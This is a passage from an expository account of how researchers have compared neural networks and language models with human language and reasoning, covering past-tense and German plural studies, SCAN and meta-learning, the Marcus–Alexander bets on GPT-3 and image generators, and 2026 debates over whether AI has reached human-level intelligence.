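Kirov and Cotterell compared the network's probabilities with the human proportions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the verbs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it separately for regular and irregular forms, because otherwise a program that always favoured *-ed* would score well without capturing any of the differences between verbs within each group. By this measure the network modelled people better than the rule-finding program did, scoring 0.48 for regular forms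 and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36.

A year later Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, showed that the result depended on the network's random starting weights. Kirov and Cotterell had reported a single network, so Corkery and her colleagues trained 20 with different starting weights. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's published figures were near the top of what Corkery and her colleagues could obtain.

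Because people vary too, Corkery and her colleagues counted each of 50 runs of the network as one speaker, taking 100 answers from each for every verb. The pooled correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. For four of the invented verbs, the networks preferred an irregular form over the regular one, which people almost never did. The old rule-finding program fitted people best on six of eight measures, which covered both production and ratings and used two kinds of correlation.

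They also stopped training early, in case the networks were learning the real verbs too rigidly. After ten passes through the data, the correlations rose to 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. Such a network predicts people's guesses about the invented verb *rife* fairly well but fails to produce *went*. With this design, networks that resembled people more on invented words were less accurate on real ones, which a researcher who measured only one of the two would have missed.

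### German plurals

English is a poor language for comparing the theories because *-ed* is both the regular ending and by far the most common one. A speaker who applies a rule and a speaker who copies the most common pattern will both say *ricked*. In 1995 Gary Marcus, Pinker and three colleagues pointed out that German plurals might distinguish the theories. German has five main plural endings, counting no ending as one, and none of them covers a majority of nouns.

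| Ending | Example | Share of nouns |
|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | *Strasse, Strassen* | 48% |
| -e | *Hund, Hunde* | 27% |
| none | *Daumen, Daumen* | 17% |
| -er | *Kind, Kinder* | 4% |
| -s | *Auto, Autos* | 4% |

The *-s* ending is rare, but Germans use it for surnames, abbreviations, recent borrowings and other words that don't resemble familiar ones. Marcus and his colleagues argued that it is the default, which speakers use when no other ending fits. A network, which generalizes from frequency and resemblance, should have great difficulty with it, because the ending is rare and the words that take it vary widely.

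They invented 24 nouns to test this. Twelve rhymed with real German words, such as *Bral*, and twelve did not, such as *Fnöhk*. If *-s* is the default, people should use it more for the nouns that don't rhyme. Forty-eight people rated the possible plurals in sentences, and *-s* scored highest for seven of the non-rhyming nouns, compared with two of the rhyming ones.

In *Inflecting when there's no majority*, McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) gave the same nouns to 150 German speakers and 25 encoder-decoder networks. They asked the speakers to produce the plurals themselves, as the networks do, and presented every noun as neuter because gender affects the choice of ending.

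| Ending | People, rhyming nouns | People, strange nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, strange nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3% | 44.7% | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| -(e)n | 25.0% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| -er | 17.4% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| -s | 4.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The results did not support either theory well. People used *-s* more for the strange nouns, but still very rarely, and their use of *-(e)n* rose by much more, which is hard to reconcile with *-s* as the sole default. The sentences in the 1995 experiment may have inflated the ratings of *-s*, since some of them presented the noun as a family name, and German family names always take *-s*. McCurdy and her colleagues also found that people preferred *-e* when producing a plural and *-(e)n* when rating one. In a third of cases, a person rated another plural above the one they had just produced.

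The networks behaved roughly as Marcus and his colleagues had predicted. Given a strange noun, they fell back on *-e*, the most common ending among similar words in their training data, while people's answers varied more. The same networks had scored 88.8% on real German nouns that were not in their training data. A defender could reply that the researchers trained them to give one correct plural for each noun, whereas Germans hear regional variants. McCurdy and her colleagues suggest adding such variation to the training data.

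### Nouns from invented adjectives

These networks were small and only inflected words. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about GPT-J, a general language model. They chose it because anyone can inspect its training data, a collection of text called the Pile. English turns adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives ending in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary, as in *sensitivity* and *attentiveness*.

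Hofmann and his colleagues generated 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked that none appeared in the Pile. They trained two much simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's training data. One was Albright and Hayes's rule-finding program. The other stores every example and treats a new adjective like the stored words it most resembles. Each program had a "type" version, which counted every word once, and a "token" version, which counted each word as often as it occurred in the Pile.

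All the programs gave the same answers for adjectives ending in *-able* and *-ish*, and GPT-J nearly always agreed, so these regular endings could not distinguish the theories. The programs often disagreed on adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous*. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule-finding program chose *-ity*, following a rule for words ending in *-tive*. The token version of the analogy program chose *-ness*, because *pepulative* resembles *manipulative* and the Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times but *manipulativity* only 26 times. GPT-J also chose *-ness*.

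In the 2024 preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues also compared the programs with the choices of 22 English speakers:

| Program | Match with GPT-J, *-ive* | Match with GPT-J, *-ous* | Match with people, *-ive* | Match with people, *-ous* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, by type | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, by token | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |
| Analogy, by type | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
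| Analogy, by token | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |

The token version of the analogy program matched GPT-J best. Its lead was clear for *-ous*, but for *-ive* its advantage over the token version of the rule program was not statistically significant. The other analogy program, which counts each word once, did worse than both rule programs on *-ive*. Alone, these figures only weakly support the claim that GPT-J works by analogy.

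A second test is more persuasive. If a model forms *selfishness* by rule, it doesn't need to store the word, so the word's frequency in the training data should make no difference. Hofmann and his colleagues compared nouns that occur at most ten times in the Pile with those that occur more than a hundred times. For all ten adjective endings tested, GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns, even with endings as regular as *-less*. A defender of rules could coherently answer that a system may store a common word and still have a rule for making new ones, but would then have to give up the prediction that made the rule theory testable here.

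The program that best matched people's choices, unlike the one that best matched GPT-J's, counted each word once. This suggests that hearing *manipulativeness* a thousand times doesn't make people much readier to say *pepulativeness*. GPT-J agreed with the majority of the speakers on 63% of the *-ive* adjectives and 50% of the *-ous* ones. GPT-4, a far more capable model, agreed on only 44% and 40%. With 50 adjectives per ending, the four-point difference between the analogy and rule programs on *-ive* is only two words, which is weak evidence about whether people use analogy or rules. But neither language model did better than the simple programs that count each word once. Janet Pierrehumbert, the linguist who led the work with Hofmann, told Ravindran (2025) that language models probably need so much training data partly because they don't build a human-like vocabulary.

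### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized connectionism as a whole, not just its account of past-tense endings. They started from a property they called systematicity, meaning that an English speaker who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Speakers don't learn one sentence without the other, as a tourist memorizing a phrasebook might.

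The symbolic theory explains this easily. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one has everything it needs to build the other. In a network, one unit might stand for John loving Mary and another for Mary loving John, with nothing to connect them. Such a network could have one thought without the other, and connectionism doesn't explain why human minds are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that an engineer could wire a network so that its patterns have parts and it processes the patterns according to how those parts are arranged. They thought that doing this would mean accepting the symbolic theory, since the network would then simply be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs, as brain cells might be.

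Connectionists disputed that they had to choose between these alternatives. Paul Smolensky proposed representing "John loves Mary" as a single pattern spread over many units, made by combining a code for John with a code for the role of lover, and so on for the other parts. The network can operate on the whole pattern without first extracting the parts, so it has structure without being a symbolic machine in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. Others trained networks and tested them on new combinations. The results were mixed, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which lists several of them, calls the evidence inconclusive.

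### SCAN

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a cleaner test in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). As they point out, a person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences. Their test, SCAN, consists of about 21,000 commands in a small artificial language, each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. Take "walk twice and jump left":

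1. "Walk twice" means doing the action two times: WALK WALK.
2. "Jump left" means turning first and then jumping: LTURN JUMP.
3. "And" means carrying out the parts in order: WALK WALK LTURN JUMP.

The researchers made the language, so they knew every rule in it and could choose exactly which combinations a network saw in training. They used the same commands in three ways.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
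|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The rest | Over 99% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 | About 21% |
| New verb | All those without "jump", and "jump" alone | "Jump" in combinations | About 1% |

In the random split, every test command closely resembles commands in the training data. A network that had learned the rules would do well on all three splits, while one that relied on these similar commands would do well only on the random split. The new-verb split is the more informative control. The network has been trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and has learned to output JUMP for "jump", yet it almost never outputs JUMP JUMP for "jump twice".

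Researchers quickly found reasons to doubt that this measured systematicity alone. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) observes that the networks had memorised regularities present in the training data. "Jump" only appeared by itself, so a learner could reasonably conclude that it doesn't combine with other words. People don't draw that conclusion because they already know how verbs behave.

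Lake and Baroni, working with João Loula, addressed this in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). They used only words that the network had seen in many combinations, and tested whether it could combine them in a new way, as in "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more than before, but still failed where they had to extract a general rule. *Jump to better conclusions* argued that a network can do well on SCAN without the kind of generalisation the test was meant to require, and proposed a reversed version in which the network must recover the command from the actions. Some networks that did well in one direction did badly in the other.

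According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a network design that processes neighbouring words together did better on SCAN than earlier networks, but its errors followed no pattern. A network that had learned the rule for "twice" would apply it to every verb, but this one did not. As with the invented verbs, it was useful to look at which items the system got wrong as well as how many. In the 2020s people tested image generators in a similar way, by asking for pictures of familiar things in unlikely combinations.

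### Training a network to be systematic

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They kept a standard type of network but changed its training. Such a network ordinarily learns one language from many examples, but they trained theirs on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up language that the network had to work out from a few examples before answering.

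In one puzzle, *dax* might mean a red circle, *wif* a green circle, and *dax fep* three red circles. The network then has to give the meaning of *wif fep*, which is three green circles. The words have new meanings in the next puzzle, so remembering that *fep* meant "three times" is useless. The network can do well across all the puzzles only by learning to work out what each word contributes and recombine the words. Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning for compositionality, a version of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that knows "twice", is given the new verb "to tiktok", and immediately understands "to tiktok twice".

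Lake and Baroni gave people and networks the same invented words and compared their answers. People gave the answer the rules required about four times in five. When they made mistakes, they tended to translate word for word, or to keep the symbols in the order of the words when a rule called for a different order. The same preferences appeared in a more open-ended task, where people and networks had to respond to instructions without any examples to learn from.

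Lake and Baroni compared seven models. The symbolic ones followed the rules perfectly but did not make human mistakes, while ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the meta-learning network was as systematic and as flexible as people. According to James Devitt's announcement for New York University, it scored as well as the human participants, and sometimes better, and both did better than the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 then available. The network's human-like errors deserve less weight than its scores, because Lake and Baroni had put such errors into its training answers. They also report results for a variant trained only on answers that follow the rules.

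Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on how one reads their challenge. If they claimed that an ordinary network cannot behave systematically, the 2023 network is a counterexample. It received no symbols or built-in rules, and it handled new words in a way the SCAN networks could not. It also could not have succeeded by looking up old answers, because the words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next.

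But Fodor had already rejected that reading in 1990, when he and Brian McLaughlin wrote that connectionists had to explain why systematicity is necessary, not just show that it is possible. On their view, the 2023 result even helps the symbolic side. Broadly similar networks are systematic or unsystematic depending on how they are trained, so being a network does not explain why people are systematic. The experiment also doesn't rule out the older suggestion that the trained network has become the hardware for a symbolic system. To decide that, researchers would have to examine how the network represents and combines the words, which its answers don't reveal.

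A connectionist can reply that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either, since one could write a program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". People may be systematic because they too get a great deal of practice. Children constantly meet new words and have to combine them with old ones. If so, people's systematicity is explained by what they learn from, and it should be patchy where they have had little practice.

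The meta-learning network is patchy in this way. It did very well on SCAN's new verbs but failed on commands that required longer sequences than it had practised, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it was not trained on. A system that had learned a rule for the meaning of "and" should have had no trouble with length, apart from the slips that come with any long task. People make such slips too, so a fair comparison would give them commands of the same length, enough time and a pencil.

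## 2020–2026: GPT-3's errors, a bet on five pictures, and the charge of moving the goalposts

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had worked with Pinker on the German plurals, tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had picked up common sense from the vast amount of text it was trained on. He typed the beginnings of short passages and let the model continue them. In a passage where someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. In one about a person who grew up in Mykonos, it wrote that the person was fluent in Creole. Marcus concluded that the attempt to learn everything from data, with almost nothing built in, had so far failed, and that it was time to consider other approaches.

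GPT-3, roughly a hundred times larger, followed within months. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd test, published a new list of failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis sorted the failures into six kinds, including errors in physical, biological and social reasoning and in keeping track of objects. As Marcus explained in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, OpenAI never gave them proper access. They borrowed somebody else's, tried about 150 prompts and published all of them.

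### Fifteen prompts, two years later

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried fifteen of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked it, and scored 4.5 on the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for a prompt about a lawyer who finds his suit trousers stained. In the new model's answer he again wore a bathing suit to court, but the answer added that this would not normally be appropriate.

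Alexander thought this followed a familiar pattern. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander expected each new list of failures to last a year or two. He argued that none of Marcus's examples had identified what the models supposedly lacked. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus, since one could fix any particular fault in ELIZA and still have a program without intelligence.

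Alexander also thought some of the prompts were unfair. The new model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as wrong because Trenton is in New Jersey. But Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess for how the text would continue. When Alexander asked more directly for the first language of someone from Trenton, the model gave English. The original prompt had an auxiliary task demand, since the model had to recognise that it was facing a reasoning problem. Alexander removed that demand and got a different result, as Piaget's critics had done with infants. However, he reworded only prompts that the model had failed, and one about keys left in a pub took two rewordings to produce an answer he fully accepted.

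### What happens when only failures are re-tested

Marcus replied that what mattered was whether the general phenomena would replicate, not the particular strings he and Davis had typed. He accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given prompt correctly, but he saw no "qualitative change". Davis pointed out that Alexander had tried only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could have found improvements but not cases where the newer models did worse.

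A language model's output is partly random, so it may fail a prompt on one attempt and pass it on the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 prompts. It fails about 50, and its developer then re-releases it unchanged under a new name. A tester who re-runs only the failed prompts will see the new version pass about 25 and may report that it fixed half of the old one's mistakes. The new version would also fail about 25 of the prompts that the old one passed, but the tester never runs those.

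Such an unchanged model would also have a 34% chance of passing at least four of six re-tested prompts, which is about what Alexander saw in his second set. With a success rate of only 20%, the chance would be under 2%. The strength of Alexander's evidence therefore depends on how often the old models would have passed these prompts on a second attempt, which he could have measured by running the old models again alongside the new one. Marcus reported, without giving counts, that Davis ran the whole *Technology Review* set on the newer model and found a much more modest improvement, with fewer absurd answers, some old errors corrected and some new ones introduced.

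GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly answered all fifteen of Alexander's prompts correctly. Both men's posts had made the prompts well known by then, so contamination of the training data may have helped.

Marcus offered his own bet that he and Davis would still find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He objected instead to inferring a missing mechanism from silly mistakes. He had put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against the model's 63%, and nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she lacks some part of the brain that adults have. With one child and about fifteen questions, the gap amounts to one or two answers, so the scores mean little. But the argument depends only on the fact that children make such mistakes and later stop. Marcus needed a reason to think that the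 models would not stop, which a list of current failures does not provide.

### Pinker's probes and Aaronson's Einstein

In the same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's response. Pinker began by separating two questions. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and the engineering question is whether making such models bigger is the way to build humanlike AI.

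Pinker read Marcus and Davis's examples as tests of the scientific hypothesis that human language works like a GPT, and denied that they were "benchmarks or long bets that they have to rest their case on". If a hypothesis survives one test, its critics can devise another. Pinker also had other evidence against this one, since GPT-3 needs far more text than a child hears and a half-trained GPT produces nothing like baby talk. He therefore held that even a future model that avoided all the blunders would not show that the hypothesis was true.

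Pinker counts the failures as evidence and seems to discount the passes, which can look like a refusal to lose. If a failure would lower the probability of a hypothesis, a pass has to raise it, because the probability before the test is an average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. But the rise may be small. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that people work like a GPT. If they do, a large enough GPT has a 90% chance of avoiding the blunders, and if they don't, it has a 30% chance. A pass then raises the probability from 10% to 25%, and a failure lowers it to under 2%. Pinker's position is consistent if he means that a pass would be some evidence that people work like a GPT but the rest of the evidence would outweigh it, which is how he put it when he appealed to "the totality of the relevant evidence".

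Later events have weakened one of Pinker's supporting arguments. He wrote that GPT-3 extrapolates text and has no way to take in or express intentions, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs. People now use language models for all of these. Developers first trained the models further to follow instructions, but this did not require the "deep thought about how to represent intentions" that he had considered necessary. A defender of Pinker could still call this training a way of adding intentions.

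Aaronson thought he and Pinker disagreed about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, not about how scientists should revise tests. Pinker called the idea meaningless. He defined intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in some environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Engineers, in his view, will build "better and better gadgets" without ever arriving at a general power to solve problems. Aaronson admitted that he had no definition, but he gave an example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson argued that nearly everyone would call that computer superintelligent, so whether anyone can build a superintelligence is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

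Pinker answered that Einstein's genius did not extend to many areas, such as world politics. He added that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps in a search through an exponentially large space of theories, and that it would not shorten the time experiments take. Aaronson replied in the comments, correctly, that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space, because it would be a copy of Einstein. Pinker is still right that experiments would limit how fast the machine could make discoveries, but that does not make the idea of such a machine incoherent.

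The example is less useful for testing GPT-3, because it identifies one machine that would count as superintelligent but gives no way to measure how close another machine is to it. Aaronson accepted this too, and wrote that one could consistently hold that all progress so far had covered 0% of the distance.

### Five pictures

Alexander had meanwhile made a bet with definite terms. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object but often combined objects wrongly. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems within months. A commenter called Vitor thought that solving them would require a model of the world and was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. They bet $100 on five pictures:

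- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best available generator for ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Like the SCAN commands, the prompts tested new combinations. A system that relied on which things usually appear together would put the lipstick on the astronaut, as DALL-E 2 did.

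Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using images from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, accepting a robot in a little hat as a farmer. His readers protested, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its professional raters to judge the images, of which they accepted only the cat. None of the llamas had a recognisable bell on its tail, and most of the basketballs were orange. Alexander withdrew the claim.

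| Date | Generator | Judge | Prompts met |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Surge AI judged again in January 2024, with five raters looking at ten images per prompt from each of two generators. Midjourney got none of its 50 right. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but failed the other three prompts every time. Two of the fox pictures were close, so Surge AI asked other staff, who had not seen the prompt, to describe them. In one picture they saw a fox floating next to the astronaut, not in the astronaut's arms. In the other, one of them took the supposed lipstick for a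 cherry in the fox's mouth. Judges who know what a picture should show may see it even when it isn't there. Pfungst had used questioners who did not know the answer for much the same reason.

OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five pictures correctly on 1 June 2025. The writer Gwern, whom the two bettors had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to attribute the basketball's orange look to the picture's yellow tint. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander presented the result as AI progress in "image compositionality", the ability to combine parts into the whole described.

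### A lenient pass mark

The terms allowed a very unreliable generator to win. Suppose that each image, independently of the others, has a probability *p* of being right. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

and the chance of managing at least three of the five prompts is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

If each image has a 10% chance of being right, *q* is about 65% and the generator wins about 77% of the time. With only one image per prompt, it would win less than 1% of the time.

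| Share of images right | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1% | under 1% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

This calculation fails for DALL-E 3, whose success rate varied widely between prompts. It got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%, and a generator with that rate on every prompt would almost certainly have won. But nine of the 11 were cats in top hats and the other two were farmers, so DALL-E 3 passed only two of the five prompts and lost. The pass mark was lenient towards a generator that was unreliable on every prompt, but it was a real obstacle to one that could not put a bell on a tail at all. The counts for each prompt are also more informative than the score of 2 out of 5, which gives the same credit for nine correct images in ten as for two.

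GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. Alexander reports that it drew each of the five pictures correctly on the first try. A generator that is right one time in ten would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that, and one that is right half the time would have about a 3% chance. GPT-4o was therefore probably right more than half the time on prompts of this kind.

### One-armed people and bicycles without wheels

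The next month, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that the result showed mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, and a developer could have trained a model on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures standing in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus wrote that he had found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour.

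Contamination is a reasonable suspicion, and new prompts of the same difficulty would test it. Marcus reported one such test himself. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and Marcus called the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. This is only one picture, but it suggests that the model had learned more than the five prompts in the bet.

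The stage picture was difficult in a different way. The errors Marcus lists for his first attempt all concern the number of parts something has. He mentions no figure in the wrong place or carrying the wrong thing, whereas the 2022 generators had put the lipstick on the wrong character. GPT-4o may have combined the figures correctly but given them the usual parts, because people have two arms and bicycles have wheels in millions of pictures. Or it may have missed details because the prompt contained so many demands. Alexander explained a failure of his own this way, a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, comparing the model to a person who has to draw a long description from memory after hearing it once. Asking for the wheel-less bicycle alone would help to decide between these explanations. If the model can draw it alone but not as part of the row, the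 length of the prompt is the likelier cause.

Marcus's method has the opposite bias to the bet's. Under the bet's rules, a model passed a prompt if any one of ten images was right, while someone hunting for counterexamples counts the model as broken if it fails any one of many prompts. A model that fails only 1% of the time has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 prompts, about as many as Marcus and Davis tried on GPT-3. They published every prompt in 2020, so readers could count the successes too. But "half a dozen in under an hour" can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many prompts Marcus tried.

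### When a revised test is legitimate

Lakatos, whose ideas Meehl drew on, called a change to a theory's secondary assumptions progressive if it predicts something new. The theory gains support when the prediction comes true. If the changes only explain away known results, the theory is degenerating.

Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. He later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Both proposals were legitimate when he made them because each gave astronomers a place to look. It would not have been legitimate to keep defending Vulcan by supposing it was ever smaller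 and darker.

Researchers who replace a test that machines have passed can meet the same standard. They have to predict which systems will fail the new test and on which items, and the prediction has to follow from their explanation of why machines passed the old one. McCoy and his colleagues did this with the HANS items.

By 2026 the argument had widened from particular errors to intelligence as a whole. In February, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. They place current language models in the second tier, which is more than anyone demands of a person before calling them intelligent. They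 object that industry leaders ask machines for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which few or no individuals could offer.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and his colleagues: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". Pinker had started from the same premise and concluded that critics were entitled to keep testing. The two positions are compatible, but a system could pass most of the tests using one shortcut, such as retrieving and recombining similar material from its training data. Chen and his colleagues therefore need some tests that a system using that shortcut would fail.

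Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and his colleagues had moved the goalposts themselves. They argue that researchers originally used "artificial general intelligence" to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his colleagues have lowered the standard to good scores on known tasks. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Ignoring a clear warning that the evidence is poor is a fault in any kind of mind, so it would be a weak reply for Chen and his colleagues to say that intelligence need not work in the human way. But this fault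 is narrower than a lack of general intelligence, and many intelligent people have it.

In a second reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) sets a standard that no result could meet. He argues that engineers can already sufficiently explain what language models do, because developers optimised them to predict tokens. A model would have to behave in ways that its known mechanism could not fully explain before we could call it intelligent. But every physical system's mechanism fully explains its behaviour, whether or not anyone knows the explanation, and by this rule people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. "Optimised to predict tokens" also describes how a model was trained without specifying what it learned to do, just as "shaped by natural selection" does not specify what a brain can do.

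The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the Daily Nous article, made a better argument from a similar starting point. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, he argues, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence from a machine built to produce them than from a person. The earlier arithmetic on shortcuts supports this. But Maudlin added that no output, however good, would persuade him by itself, citing Block's lookup table as the reason. Someone who takes this view cannot fairly present a new behavioural test as the one that would change his mind.

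Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, both sides have been using performance on one task to predict performance on others, which works for people but fails for machines. A person who wins a mathematics olympiad can surely say where she left her dry cleaning, and a person who can't will not win an olympiad. A machine's result on one of these tasks would be weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

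### Marcus's and Alexander's predictions

Marcus has done better by Lakatos's standard than the charge of moving the goalposts suggests. His core claim, that a system trained on text without an explicit model of the world will be unreliable about the world, is older than GPT-3, and his six kinds of failure date from 2020. Only the prompts have changed, and anyone who claims a general weakness has to change them once they are public. His predictions are weaker. He offered to bet that he would find many failures in GPT-4, but Alexander expected them too, so finding them would not help decide between their views.

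Alexander took more of a risk and was partly wrong. In 2022 he expected that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", that would solve all of DALL-E 2's problems. DALL-E 3 met two of the five prompts. He won the bet against someone who thought the problem was as hard as human-level AI, which is a success for his view. But the terms did not specify how the winning generator should work, so the result does not show that size made the difference, as he had claimed in the full title of his original post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. He has also made a forecast that could count against him, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as the measure.

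Marcus predicted in 2025 that counterexamples like the stage picture would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. GPT-4o's failures in 2025 cannot settle this, since newer generators have appeared and may do better or worse on the same row of figures. The prediction also doesn't specify what failure rate would count as "easy". The two men could ask a third person to write several hundred prompts by a fixed procedure and keep them private. Before the test, each man could name the failure rate that would count against him. Human illustrators who had read each prompt once would provide a comparison.

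Alexander and Marcus would also have to agree on what counts as a language model. Alexander expects the remaining errors to disappear when a system can check part of a picture against the prompt before drawing the rest. Marcus has always exempted models combined with symbolic systems from his criticism. If a generator that plans and checks its work draws the one-armed man correctly in 2027, Alexander could call it a better pattern-matcher and Marcus the hybrid he has recommended since before GPT-3.

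## 2022–2026: how finer measurement changed the results

Marcus and Alexander, who were arguing about GPT-3 in June 2022, both judged language models by counting right and wrong answers. That month, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared such counts across five families of models and found that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) did markedly better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

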